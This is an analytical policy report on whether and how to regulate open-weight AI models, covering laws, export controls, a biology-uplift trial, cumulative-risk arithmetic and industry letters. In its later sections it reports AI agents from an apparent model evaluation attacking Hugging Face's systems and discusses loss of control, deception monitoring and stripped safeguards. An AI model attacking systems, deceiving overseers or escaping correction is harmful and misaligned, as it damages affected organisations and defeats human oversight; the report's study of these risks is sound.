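Mitchell (2026) reported that Trump administration officials were considering whether to extend the administration's AI framework to open models. This would probably have little effect on Chinese developers, because the framework depends on voluntary cooperation. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen".

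California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as enacted in 2025, has no exemption for open weights. It covers developers who train models with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and has stricter rules for those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a safety framework, which an open developer can do as easily as a closed one. They must also report serious incidents, though an open developer may never learn of them. Their duty to explain how they secure weights covers only unreleased ones, so publishing weights doesn't conflict with it. New York's RAISE Act follows much of California's approach and probably treats open developers similarly.

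### What export controls can reach

Export controls can quickly cut off access to a hosted model. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes a directive that the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic on 12 June 2026. It required a licence before any foreign person could access Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. No company could disable a model that people run on their own machines.

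*The Open-Weight Paradox* reports that the Biden administration's January 2025 export controls restricted some closed models' weights but excluded any weights a developer had published. The controls were part of the wider AI Diffusion Rule. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

The regulation that replaced it concerns chips. American rules already restricted sales of advanced chips to companies with headquarters in China, but such companies could rent the same chips in other countries. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) explains that suppliers will need a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to give such companies large amounts of computing. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance". An H100 rates about 15,800 on this scale, so the limit is equivalent to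 about 760 of them. At that level, the training of gpt-oss-120b would take

2.1 million hours ÷ 760 chips = 2,763 hours, or about four months.

The rule could therefore slow the training of very large Chinese models, including open ones, without preventing a company from training a model like gpt-oss. This limit would hardly affect fine-tuning, which takes far less computing.

MacCarthy points out that an American ban on an open model could apply to companies that distribute and run such models, including Hugging Face and cloud providers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. This would make the banned model harder to find and run, but it wouldn't affect private copies or hosts outside American jurisdiction.

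A law requiring a licence to publish weights might also face a constitutional challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech. If they do, the government would have to meet a much stricter standard to stop their publication than to restrict chip exports.

### China's rules

China's 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, whether the underlying model is open or closed. Özcan and colleagues note that the Measures deal mainly with content, intellectual property and users' rights, and less with issues specific to advanced AI, such as testing for unexpected behaviour.

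Duties to control content suit a company that runs an open model as a public service better than a developer that only publishes the weights. The company can meet these duties by filtering the answers and handling complaints, but the developer can't see the answers that other people's copies produce.

China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has addressed open models more directly. According to Tse and colleagues, it recommends that developers work more closely with open-source communities to strengthen the rules on disclosing risks, define prohibited uses and clarify who is responsible for security. A developer can disclose new risks and update its list of prohibited uses after release, but it can't make people who already have the weights follow the list. DeepSeek's policy goes further by setting conditions for publishing the weights, but the company adopted it voluntarily.

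## Why researchers argue for stronger controls, and the objections

Existing laws and company policies leave most decisions about open weights to the developers. Many AI-safety researchers think that isn't enough for the most capable models. Their case rests on four claims:

1. Closed models have reached levels of ability that their own developers treat as dangerous, and open models follow within months.
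2. People can remove an open model's safeguards with modest effort.
3. Nobody can take back published weights, so a mistaken release does more damage than a mistaken delay.
4. Each release may add only a small risk, but the risks accumulate.

### What the advocates ask for

Stephen Casper and colleagues mainly want research. They list 16 unsolved technical problems and ask developers to be open about their methods and evaluations as well as their weights. Casper and one of his co-authors, Yarin Gal, also published a proposal for managing the risks of open models in *Nature* in 2025. Four of the 22 co-authors, including Gal, work at the UK AI Security Institute. According to Casper and colleagues, the options in the institute's own review include publishing test results, checking customers' identities and replacing models that prove hazardous.

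Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, want a tiered system with stricter conditions for more capable models. A developer could publish weights only if it has credible evidence that it can mitigate the risks. In an article for Transformer, they add that some weights might eventually go only to verified users for approved purposes. They also want stronger defences outside AI, such as stricter screening of DNA orders and better cybersecurity for power grids.

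In a post for Anthropic on 27 July 2026, chief executive Dario Amodei called for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. The tests would cover hacking, biology and whether a model's behaviour matches its developer's intentions. Amodei opposes a ban on open weights and calls models without dangerous abilities "a public good". He argues that stopping American businesses from using Chinese open models would not reduce misuse, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing them.

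Some people accused Anthropic, which sells closed models, of wanting a ban to protect its business. Amodei denies this, and his tests would apply to Anthropic's models too. But the tests would probably be harder for open models to pass, since a closed service can add filters and monitoring to make up for a dangerous ability. According to Kahn (2026), the investor David Sacks objects to Amodei's approach as a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that license drivers. Kahn replies that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation.

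### Whether high test scores mean real danger

Much of the evidence that closed models have become dangerous comes from companies' own classifications and from benchmarks. By August 2025, OpenAI was treating ChatGPT Agent as High capability in biology. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* cites scores on the WMDP questions of about 87% for OpenAI's o1 and 60% for human experts. Given the current lag, an open model will probably match such scores within four to eight months of a closed one, unless its developer deliberately leaves the ability out.

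A model that answers questions well may still be little help at a laboratory bench. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether models help novices with laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model the production of a virus. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, while the other 76 had only the internet. The companies' safety classifiers were off, so the conditions were closer to using an open model than to using an ordinary commercial service.

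Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% versus 55.3%), but chance could plausibly explain the difference. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

This result weakens the claim that the models of 2025 could turn novices into capable virologists, but it doesn't show that the models gave no help. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group got further on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

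The participants' work was easier than a real attack in some ways, because they had an equipped laboratory and separate, partly simplified tasks. But they had no expert help and could not study outside the sessions, and 40% of the AI group never showed a model a photograph of their work. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. Open models have also since overtaken o3, one of the models in the trial, so the result is weak evidence about the open models of late 2026, and even weaker evidence about how much they could help a trained biologist.

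Kapoor and colleagues raised a broader objection in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They argue that a study of misuse should answer six questions:

- What is the threat, and who would carry it out?
- How great is the risk without open models?
- How well do existing defences work?
- What do open models add?
- How easily could defences adapt?
- What has the study assumed, and how uncertain is it?

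They examined seven studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in six. In their preliminary analysis, open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws. They knew of no evidence that attackers had succeeded with open models, and defenders could use the same tools with better access to their own systems. They judged the added risk considerable for sexual images made without consent. People can fine-tune an open image generator to depict a particular person and run it on a phone, while the developer of a closed generator can block such requests.

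The judgement about software flaws dates from February 2024 and needs to be reassessed. It was based on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Since then, Kimi K3 has completed a whole attack on a simulated network, and Epoch AI's researchers have used GLM-5.3 to build working attacks on Firefox. Open models can now do much more than find flaws, though neither result proves that attackers have gained more than defenders.

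Researchers also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Kapoor and colleagues want evidence of added risk before anyone concludes that open models are more dangerous. Özcan and colleagues reply that the absence of a catastrophe is not evidence of safety and that waiting for clear harm could be a serious mistake. Their claim about evidence is slightly too strong. Years without a catastrophe are some evidence of safety, but only weak evidence about abilities that open models have recently gained.

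The two camps overlap. Rishi Bommasani, Kevin Klyman, Shayne Longpre and Peter Henderson co-wrote both the paper on marginal risk and Casper and colleagues' research agenda. Someone can think that studies have not yet measured the added risk properly and still want better safeguards.

### Closed models fail too

Critics of stronger controls argue that closed models aren't safe either, though few claim that an open model's refusals are hard to remove. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter from the technology industry, warns that attackers can breach or misuse closed models and that they can fail in ways outsiders can't detect.

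The programmer antirez, who created the Redis database, considers open weights the mildest of the serious risks from AI. He points out that a closed model is only a few terabytes of data, so one person with access could leak it. Developers publish open models after testing them, and usually after similar models have been available through paid services for some time. A leaked model might come out untested and before any similar model has been available.

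The risk of theft is a good reason for companies to protect unreleased weights, but it doesn't make a deliberate release safer. A thief has to get past a company's security to obtain closed weights, while anyone can download open ones. A company can also usually repair a closed model's safeguards after they fail.

antirez also expects developers to be able to leave dangerous branches of biology out of the training data once models become capable enough to need it. He thinks a model trained this way would stay safe even if someone supplied the missing texts, because it could read only so much at once. The experiments so far support filtering in small models, but OpenAI's filtering of gpt-oss seems to have failed.

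### Mistakes that nobody can undo

A developer who delays a safe model can publish it later, while one who publishes a dangerous model can't recall it. This is a reason to wait if the delay could reveal or prevent a problem. Waiting is worthwhile when

p × q × H > C.

A developer should delay a release if p × q × H > C, where p is the chance that the release would cause serious harm, q is the chance that the delay would prevent that harm, H is the cost of the harm, and C is the cost of the delay. Suppose that a catastrophe would cost $10 billion, and that a delay would have a 50% chance of preventing it but would cost $20 million in lost benefits. If p is 1%, the delay would prevent an expected $50 million in harm, so the developer should wait. If p is 0.1%, it would prevent only $5 million, so the developer should publish. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real value of p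 for any model. But they show that the irreversibility of a release isn't enough to decide whether to delay it without some estimate of how likely the harm is.

Delay can also do permanent harm. antirez points out that if AI speeds up medical research, slowing it will lead to deaths, though these will be harder to see than deaths from an attack. For open weights, however, C includes only what people lose by not having the weights. Medical researchers can still use closed models through a service during a delay. The loss is greatest for those who can't, such as hospitals that aren't allowed to send out patient records. Withholding a model permanently would also do much more harm than delaying it for a few weeks.

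How long a mistake remains dangerous depends on the kind of harm. Software companies can often repair a flaw within days of learning about it, although many users install the repair late. Amodei worries that biology will favour attackers much more. He thinks sufficiently capable models may be able to turn viruses into pandemic weapons quickly, while defences would take years even if everything went well, as they did in Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop Covid-19 vaccines. If he is right, a developer should be more cautious about a model's biological abilities than its hacking skills, even at the same estimated risk.

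### How small risks add up

If each release has a probability p of leading to a catastrophe, and the releases are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in n releases is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

The term (1 − p)^n is the chance that every release turns out well. With a 1% risk per release and 50 releases, it is 0.99^50, or about 61%, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 39%. The table gives the result for other values:

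| Risk per release | 10 releases | 50 releases | 200 releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 87% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | Over 99.9% |

A 1% risk may seem small to one developer, but the combined risk is large if 50 developers each accept it. A record without catastrophes also gives only limited reassurance, because even if the risk were 5.8% per release, there would be a 5% chance of getting through 50 releases without one.

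Assuming independence can overstate the total risk, because a new model may add almost nothing to one that attackers already have. If the 50 releases cover only five levels of ability, and only the first model at each level adds a 1% risk, the total is 1 − 0.99^5, or about 5%.

Releases may also share the same causes of success or failure. Suppose there is a 10% chance that society is badly prepared, in which case each release carries a 10% risk, and a 90% chance that it is well prepared, in which case no release causes a catastrophe. The average risk per release is still 1%, but the total over 50 releases is

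0.1 × (1 − 0.9^50) = 9.9%.

This is a quarter of the original figure. But in the badly prepared society, a catastrophe is almost certain.

Other simplifications make the total too low. The formula gives every release the same risk, although newer models are more capable. If the risk starts at 0.1% and doubles with each of the next five releases, the total over six releases is about 6%, compared with 0.6% at a constant risk. Published models can also become more dangerous over time, because attackers may combine them with newer models or build better tools for them.

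The 39% figure is therefore an illustration, not a forecast. It supports judging releases together as well as one at a time, but it can't show how strict the rules should be, because that depends almost entirely on p.

### What defenders need

Hugging Face's response to the July 2026 attack has become the main example of why defenders need open weights. The company used AI agents to examine a log of more than 17,000 events and work out what the attacking agents had done. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that after leading closed models blocked the work, the company switched to GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. Because the model ran on those machines, stolen passwords and the attacker's data also stayed on the company's systems.

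The case shows that a filter can block a defender without stopping an attacker. A company with a closed model could solve part of the problem by giving vetted security teams a less restricted version, but the teams would still have to send the company confidential data. GLM-5.2 was several months behind the best closed models, so the case doesn't show that defenders need immediate access to the newest weights. Hugging Face says its experience isn't an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

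The industry letter came out eight days later, on 24 July. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the debut of Kimi K3 prompted the letter, and the Trump administration had been weighing action against open models. Willison (2026) reports in *Open letters about AI development* that Microsoft organised the letter and that 235 companies had signed by early August, including Nvidia, Amazon and OpenAI. Anthropic was the most prominent company that didn't sign.

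The signatories acknowledge "real and distinct risks", including that modified copies are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that more people studying a model will find and repair more flaws. They ask the government to give start-ups and researchers more computing power, invest in shared datasets and tests, and avoid premature restrictions.

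The letter mainly argues against a ban, which few of the researchers who want stronger controls have proposed. Its request for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms" conflicts more directly with their case. Tests before release are meant to identify harm before it happens, and if an open-weight model causes harm after release, the developer can't withdraw it.

Three days after the letter, Nvidia and more than 100 other organisations launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, which develops and shares open tools for securing software and AI agents. The first members included Microsoft, Hugging Face and Thinking Machines, but not OpenAI, Google, Meta or Anthropic. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* asks governments to treat open models as defensive assets. It opposes blanket restrictions but supports rigorous evaluation and clear rules against malicious use,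 so many of the alliance's members could accept some of the controls researchers want.

Nvidia's contributions include a framework that makes AI agents easier to test and audit. The Linux Foundation, another founding member, says the alliance also aims to make open weights safer to build and deploy. Most of the tools announced at the launch would help organisations that choose to use them run open models safely, but would not restrain a criminal who had downloaded the same models.

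Nobody has shown that broad access helps defenders more than attackers, or the reverse. antirez argues that restricting access leaves volunteers who maintain open-source software unable to find flaws that well-connected attackers can find. Amodei thinks broad access is at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders, and wants tests to decide. A head start like the one Z.ai gave its security partners can help defenders against hacking, but it would help much less against a biological attack if vaccines take years.

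### Who decides what AI may do

Keeping the best models closed gives a few companies more power. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a closed model's developer alone decides what behaviour is acceptable, while people who download an open model can choose differently. If many businesses depend on the same closed model, a fault in it may also affect them all. The letter's signatories make a similar argument about single points of failure and weak competition.

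Some of the signatories have a commercial interest in this view. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers to run them. Google and OpenAI also signed, although both keep their most capable models closed. These interests don't make the argument wrong. However, open weights address only part of the problem. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that open weights will reduce concentration among the companies that supply chips and computing power.

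This objection applies to some controls more than others. Withholding the weights of leading models clearly concentrates power, while funding research into safeguards doesn't. Mandatory tests could favour companies rich enough to afford them, but the proposals Amodei supports would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities.

Amodei's main fear about power is that an authoritarian state will build the strongest AI and use it for military domination or repression, whether or not it publishes the weights. He therefore wants to keep advanced chips out of China and stop Chinese companies from distilling American models on an industrial scale. antirez doubts that the United States would be a safer sole holder of such power. He also wants stronger controls, but mainly on closed developers. He thinks a few chief executives have neither the background nor the legitimacy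 to make these choices for everyone, so he wants an international safety organisation to check frontier laboratories.

### Restraint that sends users elsewhere

If careful developers stop publishing weights, people who want open models will use those of less careful developers. Hedlin (2026) argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that an American ban on open weights would leave the world with Chinese models, which he considers more dangerous. He wants the US government to promise tens of billions of dollars in advance to American developers whose open models meet standards for performance and safety. Under his plan, federal agencies would prefer such models where they need to customise and host AI themselves, and companies with closed models could sell the right to use their models' outputs to train open ones.

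One developer's restraint can have little effect. Suppose ten developers each have a dangerous model and a 90% chance of deciding not to publish it. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. If one promises never to publish, the chance falls only to 61%. This calculation again assumes that the developers decide independently, but a promise might persuade others to follow. DeepSeek's policy and Z.ai's delay of GLM-5.3 show that Chinese developers sometimes hold back too.

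Hedlin is probably right that better American models would attract businesses and researchers who would otherwise use riskier ones. But a safer American model would not stop criminals from downloading a less restricted one from elsewhere. His plan also depends on methods for removing dangerous abilities and making safeguards hard to strip, which researchers have not yet shown to work on leading models.

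This objection is strongest against a single company or country withholding its models, and weak against research into safeguards, which developers everywhere could use. Mandatory tests fall in between. Amodei accepts that the tests would have to be global and include China to be effective, and thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons is possible because it is in China's interest too. Hedlin adds that the US and China would find it easier to agree on rules if both had leading open models, since their promises would be comparable.

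### Loss of control

Loss of control means an AI system acts against people's wishes and they can no longer stop or correct it. Unlike misuse, it doesn't require anyone to intend harm. Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes loss of control more likely.

*We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models*, a forum post from 2025, argues that loss of control is at least as serious a danger for open models as for closed ones. Most research on the problem assumes that whoever runs an AI system takes basic precautions, such as watching for signs of deception. The post's author expects that some of the many people who build on open models will take none.

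The author put this concern to several AI-safety researchers in 2024, and most were not very worried. They expected problems to appear first in the more capable closed models, which would give the world time to stop releasing open ones. The author sees four weaknesses in this reasoning:

- A company might not disclose the warning signs.
- Researchers have not agreed on what would count as a serious warning.
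- Other developers might continue to publish weights anyway.
- Governments have not committed to stopping them.

Restrictions on open models would also have to be global, because an uncontrolled system in one country could harm all the others. Governments might have less than a year to agree on them, and enforcing them could require severe penalties and extreme surveillance. The author does not support such restrictions today and wants researchers to look for alternatives.

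This doesn't contradict Tse and colleagues. There may be no evidence yet that openness makes loss of control more likely, and also no plan in case it does. The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring if no open model has been capable enough to cause a serious loss of control.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, thinks open models will matter less. In an exchange quoted in *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, he predicts that far more capable closed systems would probably detect and stop any group using an open model for a serious attack, though he says he isn't confident. The author replies that this would take worldwide surveillance, which few AI leaders support in public and no country could impose alone. Dangerous open models might also arrive before the closed systems meant to stop them.

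The attack on Hugging Face is some evidence for the view that problems will appear first in closed models. OpenAI (2026) describes it as an incident during a model evaluation, and antirez cites it as a sign that the first serious AI accident will probably happen inside a frontier laboratory. But it also shows an advantage of central control, because OpenAI could work with outside advisers to examine what its models had done. Someone running a modified open model might keep no records or never come forward.

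Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has argued that open models should be less likely to cause unintentional harm because many people can examine them. Outside scrutiny may well reveal a dangerous tendency sooner, but it can't fix the copies people already have. The tests Amodei proposes would be used to look for such tendencies before release, although fine-tuning could still introduce them afterwards.
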